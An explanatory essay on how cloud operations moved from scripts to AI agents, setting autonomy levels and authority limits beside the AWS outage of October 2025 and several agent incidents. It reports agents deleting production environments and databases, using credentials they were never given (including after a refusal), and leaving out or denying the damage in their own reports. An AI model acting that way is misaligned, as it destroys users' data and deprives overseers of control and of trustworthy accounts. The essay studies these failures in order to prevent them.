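# From automation to autonomy in digital infrastructure, and how much control people should keep

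## How infrastructure went from scripts to agents

Digital infrastructure is the data centres, networks, clouds and databases on which other services run. A shop's checkout page, a hospital's booking system and a bank's app all depend on machines and software that their users never see. For decades engineers kept these working by typing commands, and then by writing programs that issued the commands for them. More recently some operators have given part of the work to AI agents, which choose some of the steps themselves.

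Digital infrastructure has moved from automation toward autonomy. Automation means carrying out actions that people specified in advance, under conditions they also specified, such as running a backup every night at 2 a.m. Autonomy means choosing which action to take, within some limit, without a new human decision. A program that investigates a slow database and then chooses whether to restart it, move it to another machine or call an engineer has some autonomy, even though people drew up the options.

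### What operators do

Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, divide the work of managing rented cloud infrastructure into provisioning, updates and monitoring. Provisioning means creating virtual machines, networks and gateways and connecting them. Updates change these resources as needs change, and some are riskier than they look. Attaching a disk leaves a virtual machine running, but switching the machine to a different pricing type can force the engineer to destroy and rebuild it. Monitoring means watching the health of all these resources and fixing what breaks.

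Engineers do all this by clicking through a web portal, typing commands, calling code libraries, or writing infrastructure-as-code, a file that declares the resources they want and leaves a tool to work out the steps. All four methods use the provider's programming interface, the set of requests its systems accept, and every operation the cloud allows can be performed through it. A software agent can send the same requests as an engineer, and the provider can refuse them in the same way.

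The hardest part of the job is handling incidents, periods when a service misses its operating targets or is at serious risk of missing them. Operators have to detect the fault, diagnose it, act, and confirm that the service has recovered. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) divides the same work into more stages. It adds triage (grouping alerts and finding an owner) and localisation (ranking the likely places to look) between detection and diagnosis, and learning at the end.

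Their own example shows why this is difficult. A new release of a payment service keeps objects in a cache that has no size limit. Memory fills up, and the service keeps stalling while it tries to free some. Payment calls slow down, so the checkout service gives up waiting and sends them again, and the repeated calls add load until checkout misses its target. The alert reports slow checkout, which is only a symptom. The impact is abandoned orders, and the cause is the release of a different service. Restarting the payment service empties its memory and improves the graphs for a while, but the leak remains. A rollback, which returns a system to its state before a change, removes the cause, but the incident isn't over until response times and the queues of waiting work are back to normal.

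### Why operators automated

Google describes its reasons for automating in *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering, its term for the discipline of running large services. In late 2008, the engineers who looked after the database behind Google's advertising products tried running it on Borg, a system that spreads programs over a shared pool of machines. Borg moves programs between machines, often once or twice a week. Whenever it moved a master copy of the database, the copy that accepts changes, an engineer had to switch the service to another copy, which took 30 to 90 minutes. This limited the database to 99% availability at best, which is more than three and a half days of downtime a year. The team's targets allowed less than 30 seconds for each switch.

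No procedure that waits for a person fits into 30 seconds, so more staff would not have helped. In 2009 the team finished a program called Decider that made the switch within the limit 95% of the time, and the team's hours of routine work fell by 95%. Automation had advantages besides speed. Google also points out that people who perform the same action hundreds of times do not do it the same way every time, and that a fix to a program stays fixed.

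The volume of work pushes in the same direction. Malik (2026), who works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, writes in *From Reactive to Autonomous* that a major cloud provider runs tens of millions of network devices in hundreds of data centres and handles thousands of incidents a day. Malik concludes that no amount of hiring can make expertise grow as fast as infrastructure. However, Malik builds the alternative to hiring, and the paper gives no hiring figures to support the claim. The case for automating the advertising database is narrower but harder to dispute, because people could not have met the deadline.

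### The autonomic idea

The ambition to go beyond scripts long predates today's AI systems. In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, proposed computers that manage themselves, and that October IBM warned in a manifesto that software was becoming too complex for people to run. Horn called the idea autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that controls heart rate and body temperature without conscious thought. Kephart and Chess (2003) turned it into a design in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*.

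Kephart and Chess expected autonomic systems to configure, tune, repair and protect themselves. Their building block pairs a managed element, which can be anything from a printer to a database to an entire service, with an autonomic manager that controls it. In a continuous loop, the manager monitors the element and its surroundings, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes the plan, using a shared store of knowledge at each step. Administrators supply policies that state what they want, and the manager determines how to achieve it.

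They sketch a repair in an accounting system. An upgrade installs five new software modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system immediately returns to its old version. A diagnostic component then uses the log files and a map of the dependencies between modules to work out which of the three caused the problem. It sends a ticket to a human developer, who repairs the code.

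Kephart and Chess also predicted that automated functions would first collect information for administrators, then suggest courses of action, and later make and carry out lower-level decisions, as the technology improved and people's "faith in them" grew. In their account, the step from advice to action depends on what people are willing to hand over as well as on what the machine can do.

### From typed commands to agents

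Malik sorts the history of cloud network operations into five generations: manual operations, scripted automation, rule-based automation, AI-assisted operations and autonomous operations. Each has a typical way of failing. The generations describe how an organisation mostly works, and a real organisation will have parts of several at once.

Under manual operations, engineers log in to devices, run diagnostic commands, read the output and make repairs by hand. Resolving an incident takes hours or days. Engineers keep what they know in their heads, chat logs and informal notes, so the typical failure is dependence on key people. For example, when a senior engineer leaves, nobody else knows why a particular router needs special treatment.

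In scripted automation, a person still diagnoses the fault and decides which script to run and when, but the script carries out the repair, so junior staff can handle faults that used to need an expert. Google describes how such scripts tend to develop, using database failover as an example. An engineer first keeps a script in a personal folder. Then someone adds support for the database to a general script that everybody uses. Later the database ships with its own script, and finally it detects the problem and fails over without human help.

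The typical failure of this generation is script sprawl, in which an organisation piles up thousands of scripts with unclear owners, overlapping functions and too few tests. Google had tens of thousands of lines of script, spread over dozens of teams, just for bringing a new cluster of machines into service. For a time a dedicated team ran this process, but the underlying systems were changing more than a thousand times a day and the team no longer knew the services well enough to keep up, so the scripts missed new steps and broke on new settings.

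An operator who has a script still has to decide when to run it. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) paraphrases a senior engineer as saying that triggering a script at exactly the right moment is often the hardest part. Rule-based automation makes that decision in the cases its rules cover, and people handle the rest. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and an action. For example, a rule might restart a program when a memory alarm arrives, if usage has stayed above 90% for five minutes.

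The typical failure here is brittleness. A rule covers only the situations its writers foresaw, and a true-or-false condition cannot express a partial match to a known fault. Google once set up a large storage cluster that left the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, another piece of automation treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine had no storage set up and was safe to wipe. It erased all the cluster's data at once, though the data survived in live copies elsewhere. The payment leak would expose the same weakness with less damage. The restart rule would work as written, lowering memory each time it fired, but the leak would continue and memory would climb again.

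Malik's model has no separate place for controllers, though much cloud infrastructure now depends on them. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines, is built around them. Kubernetes' *Controllers* explains the idea with a thermostat. Someone sets the temperature, and the device keeps comparing the setting with the actual room temperature and turns the heating on or off. Similarly, an operator declares that ten copies of a certain version of the payment service should be running. If a controller finds only nine, it requests another. The advantage over a rule is that nobody has to list the events that might leave nine copies. Kubernetes uses many small controllers, each managing one aspect of the system, and its design allows for the possibility that a busy cluster might never reach a stable state.

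Borg works similarly. Thousands of machines fail, go for repair and return to service each day without any effort from Google's reliability engineers, and Google calls the result "autonomous, as opposed to automated". By the definitions given earlier, it is mostly very good automation, because people declared the target and wrote the corrections. A controller also restores the state it was given even if that state contains a mistake. If the leak crashes a copy of the payment service, the controller starts another copy of the same leaking version.

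AI-assisted operations, often called AIOps (AI for IT operations), introduced models that learn from data. The models use telemetry (the measurements, logs and request traces that running systems produce) to score anomalies, group related alerts, rank suspect services and suggest repairs. Later models, as Zhao and colleagues recount, added a map of the dependencies between services to separate the component that caused a problem from those affected by it. Most of these systems are still fixed pipelines that feed the same kind of prepared input to the same model every time. An engineer decides and acts, so they can catch a wrong suggestion before it does harm, but for familiar faults this is slower than a rule. Malik links this generation to recommendation fatigue, in which engineers see so many false alarms that they stop reading the suggestions and the system no longer helps them.

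Malik's last generation, autonomous operations, lets AI agents act without approval for each action. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing, choosing a step and using software tools. Usage varies a good deal. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition and set two companies' versions side by side: OpenAI speaks of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic puts the weight on language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. Zhao and colleagues apply a test. They count a system as agentic if it has at least two of these properties:

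- an explicit operational goal
- a record of the investigation, or of competing explanations, that persists from step to step
- repeated selection of what to observe or which tool to use
- a decision to stop, escalate or act that rests on new evidence

An agent differs from a pipeline because it chooses each step based on what the previous one found. Its fluency in language has little to do with the difference. For example, when an agent detects slow responses, it retrieves request traces. If the traces show that several services could be the cause, it checks which of them changed recently.

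Google's AI Operator is a current example. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper from May 2026 by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how it takes in an alert, runs several investigations in parallel, tests hypotheses about the cause and selects a repair. After the repair, it waits for a set period. It stops if the alert clears. Otherwise, it begins a new investigation that includes the failed repair as evidence. When it cannot find a cause, it hands its notes to an engineer. This is recognisably IBM's loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, with a language model in place of the 2003 design's policies and purpose-built diagnostic components. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2024), which reuses the older article's title, examines whether language models can finally make autonomic computing work for microservices, the small, separately deployed programs that make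 up many cloud services.

Google says it is moving to agents because its systems are becoming more complex. Developers with AI assistants produce far more code, and Google's white paper expects development to run at up to four times its earlier pace. It argues that fixed automation can no longer fully cope with the resulting systems. However, Google does not want agents everywhere. *AI in SRE*, a blog post by Malesevic and Heiser that accompanies the white paper, says that processes which classic automation already handles well do not need replacing. It also warns that today's AI-based systems are "not always deterministic", so an agent may respond differently to the same alert the second time, while fixed automation would respond the same way.

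Autonomous operations typically fail through authority creep. Malik writes that without firm boundaries, such systems gradually take actions beyond those anyone has checked them on. Better diagnosis does not fix this, because the problem is what the system is allowed to do.

### Capability and authority

A system's capability is what it can do, and its authority is what it may do without a new human decision. A system can have much of one and little of the other. A model might be able to trace a memory leak to the responsible release within a minute but have no write access, which is permission to change a running system. A ten-year-old restart rule has write access but cannot diagnose anything.

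Zhao and colleagues sort systems by authority, on a five-level scale, whereas most earlier surveys of the field sort them by task, data type or model type. A system's level is the strongest action it takes without a new human decision, regardless of its model size, fluency or number of cooperating agents.

| Level | What the system may do | What the person must do | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
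| L0: offline analysis | Score, classify or rank data that people supply | Interpret the result and act | Valid data; scores that match real frequencies |
| L1: copilot | Retrieve, summarise, explain and recommend | Select the evidence and carry out every action | Sources for each claim; stated uncertainty |
| L2: read-only investigator | Query telemetry and documents repeatedly, choosing each query | Approve the conclusions and every change | Read-only tools; limits on queries; an audit log; a rule for when to stop |
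| L3: supervised operator | Prepare a bounded action, or execute one that a person has explicitly approved | Authorise the change | Checks beforehand; a preview; an approval gate; rollback |
| L4: bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and execute reversible actions that people approved in advance | Set the policy and review exceptions | An action envelope; canaries; checks afterwards; a kill switch |

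Among these safeguards, an audit log records who or what took each action, when, and with whose permission. An approval gate holds an action until a person allows it. An action envelope defines which actions an agent may take without asking, on which targets and in what amounts. A canary tests a change on a small part of a system before the rest receives it.

The scale's L3 fills a gap in Malik's model between AI-assisted operations, where a person decides and executes everything, and autonomous operations, where the system needs no approval for individual actions. At L3, the software does the work but needs a person's approval.

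Google also uses the labels L0 to L4, but with different meanings. On Google's scale, described by Papapanagiotou and colleagues, software at L2 makes a change once a person has approved it, and software at L3 acts without approval in well-defined cases. These levels match L3 and L4 on the Zhejiang scale, described by Zhao and colleagues. Google's L4 is an agent that works out its own sequence of steps through an unfamiliar incident and changes course as results come in, and the Zhejiang scale has no level for that.

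Zhao and colleagues also write the relation between choosing and being allowed as a formula. Its core, slightly simplified, is:

$$d_t \text{ is an action} \;\Rightarrow\; d_t \in A_t^{\text{allowed}}$$

Here $d_t$ is the agent's decision at time $t$, which may be to run a query or a test, take an action, ask a human for help, or stop. The agent bases this decision on its current view of the candidate causes, everything it has observed so far, the map of dependencies between services, its operational knowledge, its catalogue of tools, and its policies and permissions. Any action it takes must be in $A_t^{\text{allowed}}$, the set of actions it may take at time $t$ without a new human decision.

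More observation can make the agent more certain of its diagnosis, but it doesn't expand the set of allowed actions. An agent that is 99% certain a rollback will help has no more permission to perform one than it had at 60%. The $t$ on the set means that the allowed actions can change over time, since an action that is acceptable on a quiet night may not be at peak traffic. When Google's gateway for agent actions finds elevated risk, for example, it turns a request to act alone into a request for an engineer's approval.

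The allowed set depends on which of the five levels a system is at. From L0 to L2, it contains no changes to the running system. At L3, it is empty until a person approves a change, and then it contains only that change. At L4, it is the action envelope. The formula is only a requirement, and a language model can still choose an action outside the set. Something other than the model has to enforce the boundary, which is why Zhao and colleagues want to keep credentials and general command access out of the model's reach.

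### One leak at five levels

The payment service shows what the levels mean in practice. Zhao and colleagues use the leak to explain what a root cause is and do not apply their table to it, but most of what would happen can be worked out from the table. Suppose the faulty release went out at noon and checkout missed its target at two.

At L0, an engineer exports the afternoon's measurements and gives them to a model that ranks the likely causes. The ranking may well be misleading, because retries can make an affected service look worse than the faulty one, so checkout could come first and the payment service second. The engineer has to know this, look further down the list, connect the rising memory curve with the noon release, roll the release back, and watch the queues drain. The software saves some searching, but the engineer still does everything that requires judgement.

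An L1 copilot interprets the evidence an engineer gives it and recommends a response. Here, the engineer supplies the alert, the memory graph and the list of recent releases. The copilot reports that the payment service's memory has climbed steadily since noon, identifies an earlier incident with the same pattern, and recommends a rollback. It also gives its confidence level and cites a source for each claim. Because the engineer chose the evidence, a wrong choice, such as only checkout's own logs, would have produced a well-written explanation of the wrong problem. The engineer also judges the advice and types the rollback command.

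At L2 the system gathers the evidence itself. After an alert, it pulls traces of slow checkouts and finds that the delay is in the payment calls. It then checks the payment service's memory use and release history. This leaves two possible explanations, a memory leak in the new release or an unusual surge of customers. To distinguish between them, it looks for more evidence and finds that a few copies still running the old version handle the same traffic with flat memory use. This points to a leak, so the system stops and reports its conclusion. It cannot restart even one copy itself. An engineer reads the report, accepts or rejects the conclusion, and makes any change.

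At L3, the system follows the same investigation by preparing a rollback. It checks that the old version is still available and works with the current database, shows what the rollback would change, and waits at the approval gate. The engineer no longer has to work out what is wrong with checkout and only decides whether this change should go ahead now. That is much quicker, and a tired person can also do it with a click. If the engineer approves, the system performs the rollback and tests the result.

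At L4, people decide in advance what the system may do. Weeks before the incident, the payment team wrote a policy that allows the system to roll back any release less than a day old, one service at a time, provided it begins with a twentieth of the copies. On the afternoon of the incident, the system detects the slowdown, traces it, and rolls back that twentieth. When memory levels off there, it extends the rollback to the rest. It closes the incident only when response times and queues are normal again. The engineer learns of it from a notification and can halt the process at any point with the kill switch.

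If the noon release had also changed the format of the payment records, rolling back would lose the orders taken since. The rollback would then be irreversible and fall outside the envelope, so the system would have to stop and call someone, however good its diagnosis. Approving too few actions can also cause trouble. If the team had approved only restarts, an L4 system that diagnosed the leak correctly could still only restart the service again and again until a person stepped in.

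The same model could have done the analysis in all five cases. The cases differed in the credentials it held, the tools it could use and the decisions people had reserved for themselves. At L2, a better model would have found the leak sooner but still could not have undone the release. In Malik's own network, the system's recommendations were right 94% of the time, but that alone did not win approval for it to act on them. Zhao and colleagues hold that an operator should raise a system's level only on evidence from trials at the level of authority in question, and should lower it again when the tools, the telemetry or the approved range of actions changes materially. Swapping in a more capable model changes what the system can do, but its permissions stay the same until someone entitled to expand them does so.

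## How a script fails and how an agent fails

Automation can cause large failures without any AI agent. On 19 and 20 October 2025, an automation fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted its Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours. Over the next six months, AI agents played a part in two smaller failures, one inside AWS and one at a small software company. Engineers could find the October fault in fixed logic, reproduce it and correct it. They can't correct an agent's choice by fixing a line of code, so overseeing agents takes different methods.

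### The AWS outage of October 2025

DynamoDB is an AWS database service that many customers and many of AWS's own services depend on. To use it, a program first looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, which returns the addresses of load balancers, machines that spread incoming traffic over other machines. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB in each region. The records have to change whenever equipment fails or AWS adds capacity, so software updates them.

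AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two parts of this software. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a new plan, which lists them and sets how much traffic each should get. Enactors apply the plans in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors work independently in separate groups of data centres, so updates continue if one fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes much older plans.

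The outage began with an unlikely coincidence of timing:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, found that it was newer than the last one, and started to apply it. Unusual delays then forced it to retry several updates.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them to every address.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan there with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
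4. The fast Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan for being many generations behind. That plan was now the one in use, so DynamoDB's main address was left with an empty DNS record.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not make new connections to DynamoDB in the region. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and finished repairing the records manually at 2:25.

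The knock-on failures lasted much longer. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, has a management system that holds a lease on each physical server and checks in with the server every few minutes. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases ran out during the night. When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew so many leases at once that the renewals timed out before finishing, and every failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers tried several remedies before limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines, and all the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

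By then a backlog of network settings had built up, and new virtual machines were starting without working connections. An automatic health check tested these machines before their settings arrived. Its results alternated between failing and healthy, and the software kept removing load balancer capacity even where the equipment was sound. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off part of this automation, which restored the healthy capacity. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m.

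Afterwards, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans. This was drastic, since AWS calls the software crucial, but AWS knew exactly what to switch off and what to correct before switching it on again.

Outsiders could also reproduce the fault, a race condition, which is an error that appears only when steps run in a particular order. Ten days after the outage, Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a simplified model of the system from AWS's public summary, with one Planner and two Enactors. A model checker is a program that searches the possible orders of events for one that breaks a stated rule. In the order it found, the fast Enactor applied plan 4, the slow one put plan 3 back into use, and the clean-up deleted plan 3. Younas fixed the model by making the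 steps run as a single uninterruptible unit.

*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) rebuilt the model in another language and narrowed the fault further. In its first version, each Enactor finished its work without interruption, so the race could not happen. The race appeared once the model split that work into separate steps for receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Neither model contains AWS's code, so they confirm only that the logic AWS described can fail in the way AWS said it did.

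### The Cost Explorer dispute

Two months later, a much smaller failure at AWS led to an argument about whether AI had caused it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending, was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

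Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI, and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, prompted no customer inquiries, and could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

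The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon first said the claim that this event had affected AWS was "entirely false", and later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon's distinction between access control and AI autonomy works only if one of them could have caused the interruption alone. If the role had been as narrow as Amazon intended, Kiro might still have chosen to delete the environment, but AWS's systems would have blocked the request. The role's excess permissions would also have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a less drastic repair. If the newspaper's account is right, the interruption needed both the permission and the choice, but Amazon mentioned only the permission in its statement.

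Amazon is right that a person or a script with the same role could have deleted the environment. But a script would have done so only if someone had written the deletion into it, and an engineer only if they thought deleting a live system was a sensible repair. The important comparison is how often agents and people make such choices. Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

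Amazon's case would be stronger if an engineer had read and approved the agent's proposal, because the agent would not have acted autonomously and the mistake would have been a person's. By default Kiro asks before it acts, so either the engineers had changed that setting or someone allowed the deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that no one reviewed the deletion, but the employee is anonymous and Amazon has not published a detailed account.

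Afterwards Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The new rule does not settle the dispute over whether the cause was simple user error. The Decoder finds the rule hard to reconcile with that explanation, but peer review is also an ordinary remedy for user error. The rule does more than correct one role, because a second person must review a choice before it takes effect, whether an engineer or an agent made it. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

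Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents in isolated test environments and ran current models in them. Their cloud version of the Kiro deletion was one of the few rebuilds in which no model ever did the reported harm. They blame the public reports, which give the harmful command but little of what led up to it. AWS published a long technical account of the October outage and only a few paragraphs on Cost Explorer, which partly explains why the deletion was harder to reproduce than the race, which Younas reproduced quickly. But an agent's failure also takes more to document. Younas needed only a description of the logic, whereas reproducing an agent's choice may require the model version, its instructions, the earlier conversation and the output of every tool it used.

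### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

Accounts of the case conflict. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says the agent found an AWS key, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting provider, Railway, were closer to the events. Both describe a Railway token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and Crane says the agent was working on a test system.

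Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it encountered a credential that did not match. It chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token to authorize the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete production data. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds.

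Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they seemed to be gone too, and Crane had to restore a copy that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and confirms the token and the request. Crane complains that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token and that this one had the broadest access possible. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours, but the agent used an older route through the programming interface, which deleted immediately. Railway has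 since added the same delay there.

Railway recovered most or all of the data. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether recovery was possible. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as apparently complete. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data again. Retellings that rely only on Crane's first post make the loss look permanent.

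As at AWS, the failure required several conditions together. The agent had to choose deletion, the token had to permit it, and the interface had to carry it out immediately. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 events, treats agent failures in general as system failures, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools and delegated authority.

A better model would not necessarily have prevented the deletion. Crane stresses that PocketOS was using Anthropic's flagship model and had given it explicit safety rules. Three months later the Russian journalist Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that the newer Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups restored only part of its data.

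### What agents change

During the October outage, the DNS software did only what its programmers had written, applying plans and deleting old ones, but in an order they had not foreseen. A reviewer could have found the flaw in the logic beforehand, as a model checker did afterwards. That kind of review could not have found the PocketOS failure, because nobody had written "search other files for a token and delete a volume" as a step in a staging task.

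In reported failures, agents often do harm outside the project they are working on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents that damaged or leaked files and found such harm in 42% of them. Operators can decide which requests the surrounding systems will accept from an agent, even though they cannot list everything it might try.

**Agents can inherit permissions meant for a person.** Kiro reportedly had the engineer's permissions, and the Cursor agent used a token that Crane had made for a different job. People often hold broad permissions because their work varies and their employers trust them to know when to use that access. An agent with the same permissions doesn't gain that knowledge. As Abdelwahab puts it, a person knows that production and staging mean different things even when the interface treats them the same.

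Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested whether agents would use a credential nobody had given them (*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*). They restricted the agents' permissions and planted an administrator's credential in a database table. The agents read and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. That is rare, but in most trials the agent never came near the credential. One model used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. These were small models, so the rates may not hold for the strongest agents. Even so, an agent needs its own identity and permissions, and operators have to keep other people's credentials out of its reach.

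**Different behaviour on different runs.** Fixed automation can also vary between runs. The DNS software had applied plans successfully for a long time before the timing went wrong. The variation was in the order of a few known steps, and a program can search through those orders. An agent can also take different steps each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent reaches the same result each time separately from whether it takes a similar path. It points out that changing paths make compliance audits harder and alter the ways an agent can fail.

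An agent's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports tests in which agents repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions. Results varied on 18% of the tasks for the steadiest model and on 46% for the least steady. In a larger set of 87 tasks, the least steady model passed 24 at least once in five attempts, but only 12 all five times. An operator who had watched one successful run could not have known whether the model would pass that task every time.

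Harmful mistakes are less random than this suggests. Wang and colleagues paired nearly every rebuilt incident with a control version that lacked only the suspected hazard. For example, in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. In the rebuilt version, the software's tests run on the live database and wipe it, while in the control they use a temporary one. Current models destroyed the data in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 without it. Across all incidents, five models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Differences between situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models only 2%.

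So an agent's failure can be reproduced, but as a rate. Clean trials then say less than they seem to. If an agent does no harm in $n$ trials, the upper end of the 95% interval that Wang and colleagues use for its true rate of harm is about

$$\frac{3.84}{n + 3.84}$$

This gives 20% after 15 clean trials and 11% after 30. Getting it below 1% would take about 380 clean trials, and the results would apply only to the situation tested.

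Correcting an agent also means reducing how often it fails, whereas Younas's change made the race impossible in the model. Wang and colleagues tested remedies in the situations where each model failed most often. When they repeated the relevant rule in the user's message, the models still did harm in 67% to 80% of runs. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 1 run in 40 for one model, but the rate for others was as high as 62%. Giving the tests their own database removed the hazard and was far more dependable than any wording. Operators who rely on instructions alone accept some rate of failure, and they should measure it again whenever the model or its surroundings change.

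An agent can improvise at the speed of a script. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and in September 2026 a developer's coding agent allegedly deleted more than 460 files a second, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. Scripts are just as fast, and DynamoDB's addresses disappeared immediately, but engineers can examine a script's destructive steps before it runs. A person who improvises usually works slowly enough for a colleague to object. Someone watching a dashboard can do nothing useful in nine seconds, so a check has to come before the agent acts, or the system has to delay the action's permanent effect.

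A script gives no reasons, but an engineer who doubts its output can read the code. An agent gives explanations that sound plausible whether or not they are true. Wrong explanations can cause trouble even if the agent has no write access. In March 2026, after several outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that one of them involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports that an internal document promised "controlled friction" for changes to critical parts of the site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

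Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal the danger either. Wang and colleagues had a model examine the transcripts of 164 harmful runs. In 64 of them, a tool's output had shown the agent the hazard before it acted, but the agent never named it beforehand in its own text. An engineer who approved actions based on that text would have seen no reason to object.

An agent's explanation of its own failure is also unreliable. Crane published what he called the agent's confession, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This fits the facts, but a model can write an explanation that fits the facts without describing what caused the mistake. Often the explanation is false or incomplete. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one model's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs. Kaya and colleagues recount that after the original Replit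 deletion, the agent wrote to its user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback then restored the data. Operators therefore have to establish what happened from the state of the system and from records that the agent does not write.

### What scripts and agents share

Hidden dependencies made both kinds of failure worse. During the October outage, some customers of Redshift, an AWS data analysis service, could not run queries in any region because Redshift relied on a login service in Northern Virginia. At PocketOS, the backups depended on the volume they were supposed to protect. Switching between scripts and agents removes neither problem, so someone has to find such dependencies before something fails.

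Ordinary software can also act on wrong information that looks valid. In an emergency, AWS's customer support site moved to another region as designed. The site could also bypass a system that supplied account details if that system stopped responding. But the system kept responding with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate users.

Cascading failures can also happen without AI. The load balancer software removed capacity because a health check had failed. This is normally the right response, but repeated removals left some applications with too little capacity. AWS's remedy is to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The limit applies whether or not a removal is justified, so it would constrain a mistaken agent as well as a mistaken rule.

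## Limiting what an agent is allowed to do

Operators can limit an agent by checking each of its requests outside the model before it reaches the infrastructure, much as AWS limits its load balancer software.

### From tool call to infrastructure

Suppose checkout is slow again, and at 2:20 p.m. an agent decides to restart two of the payment service's 20 copies. The agent can change things only by calling tools, and the operator decides which tools it has.

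A typed tool accepts only parameters of stated kinds. The restart tool might take a service name, an environment and a number of copies, so the agent cannot use it to write its own commands. With a general command line, the same agent could restart the service, erase its disk or change its own permissions, and the checking software would have to work out from the command's text which of these it would do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, argues against broad command-line access as the default. Zhao and colleagues want every tool to declare its inputs, the identity it runs under, its time limit, its cost and the kind of side effects it has.

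An agent's call goes to a broker, a program between the agent and the platform. The broker confirms which agent sent the call and checks the parameters, rejecting invalid requests such as one to restart minus one copies. It also removes secrets, records where information came from and counts the call against the agent's budget. A policy engine then compares the request with the operator's rules. The broker runs the request, refuses it or holds it at an approval gate for a person to review.

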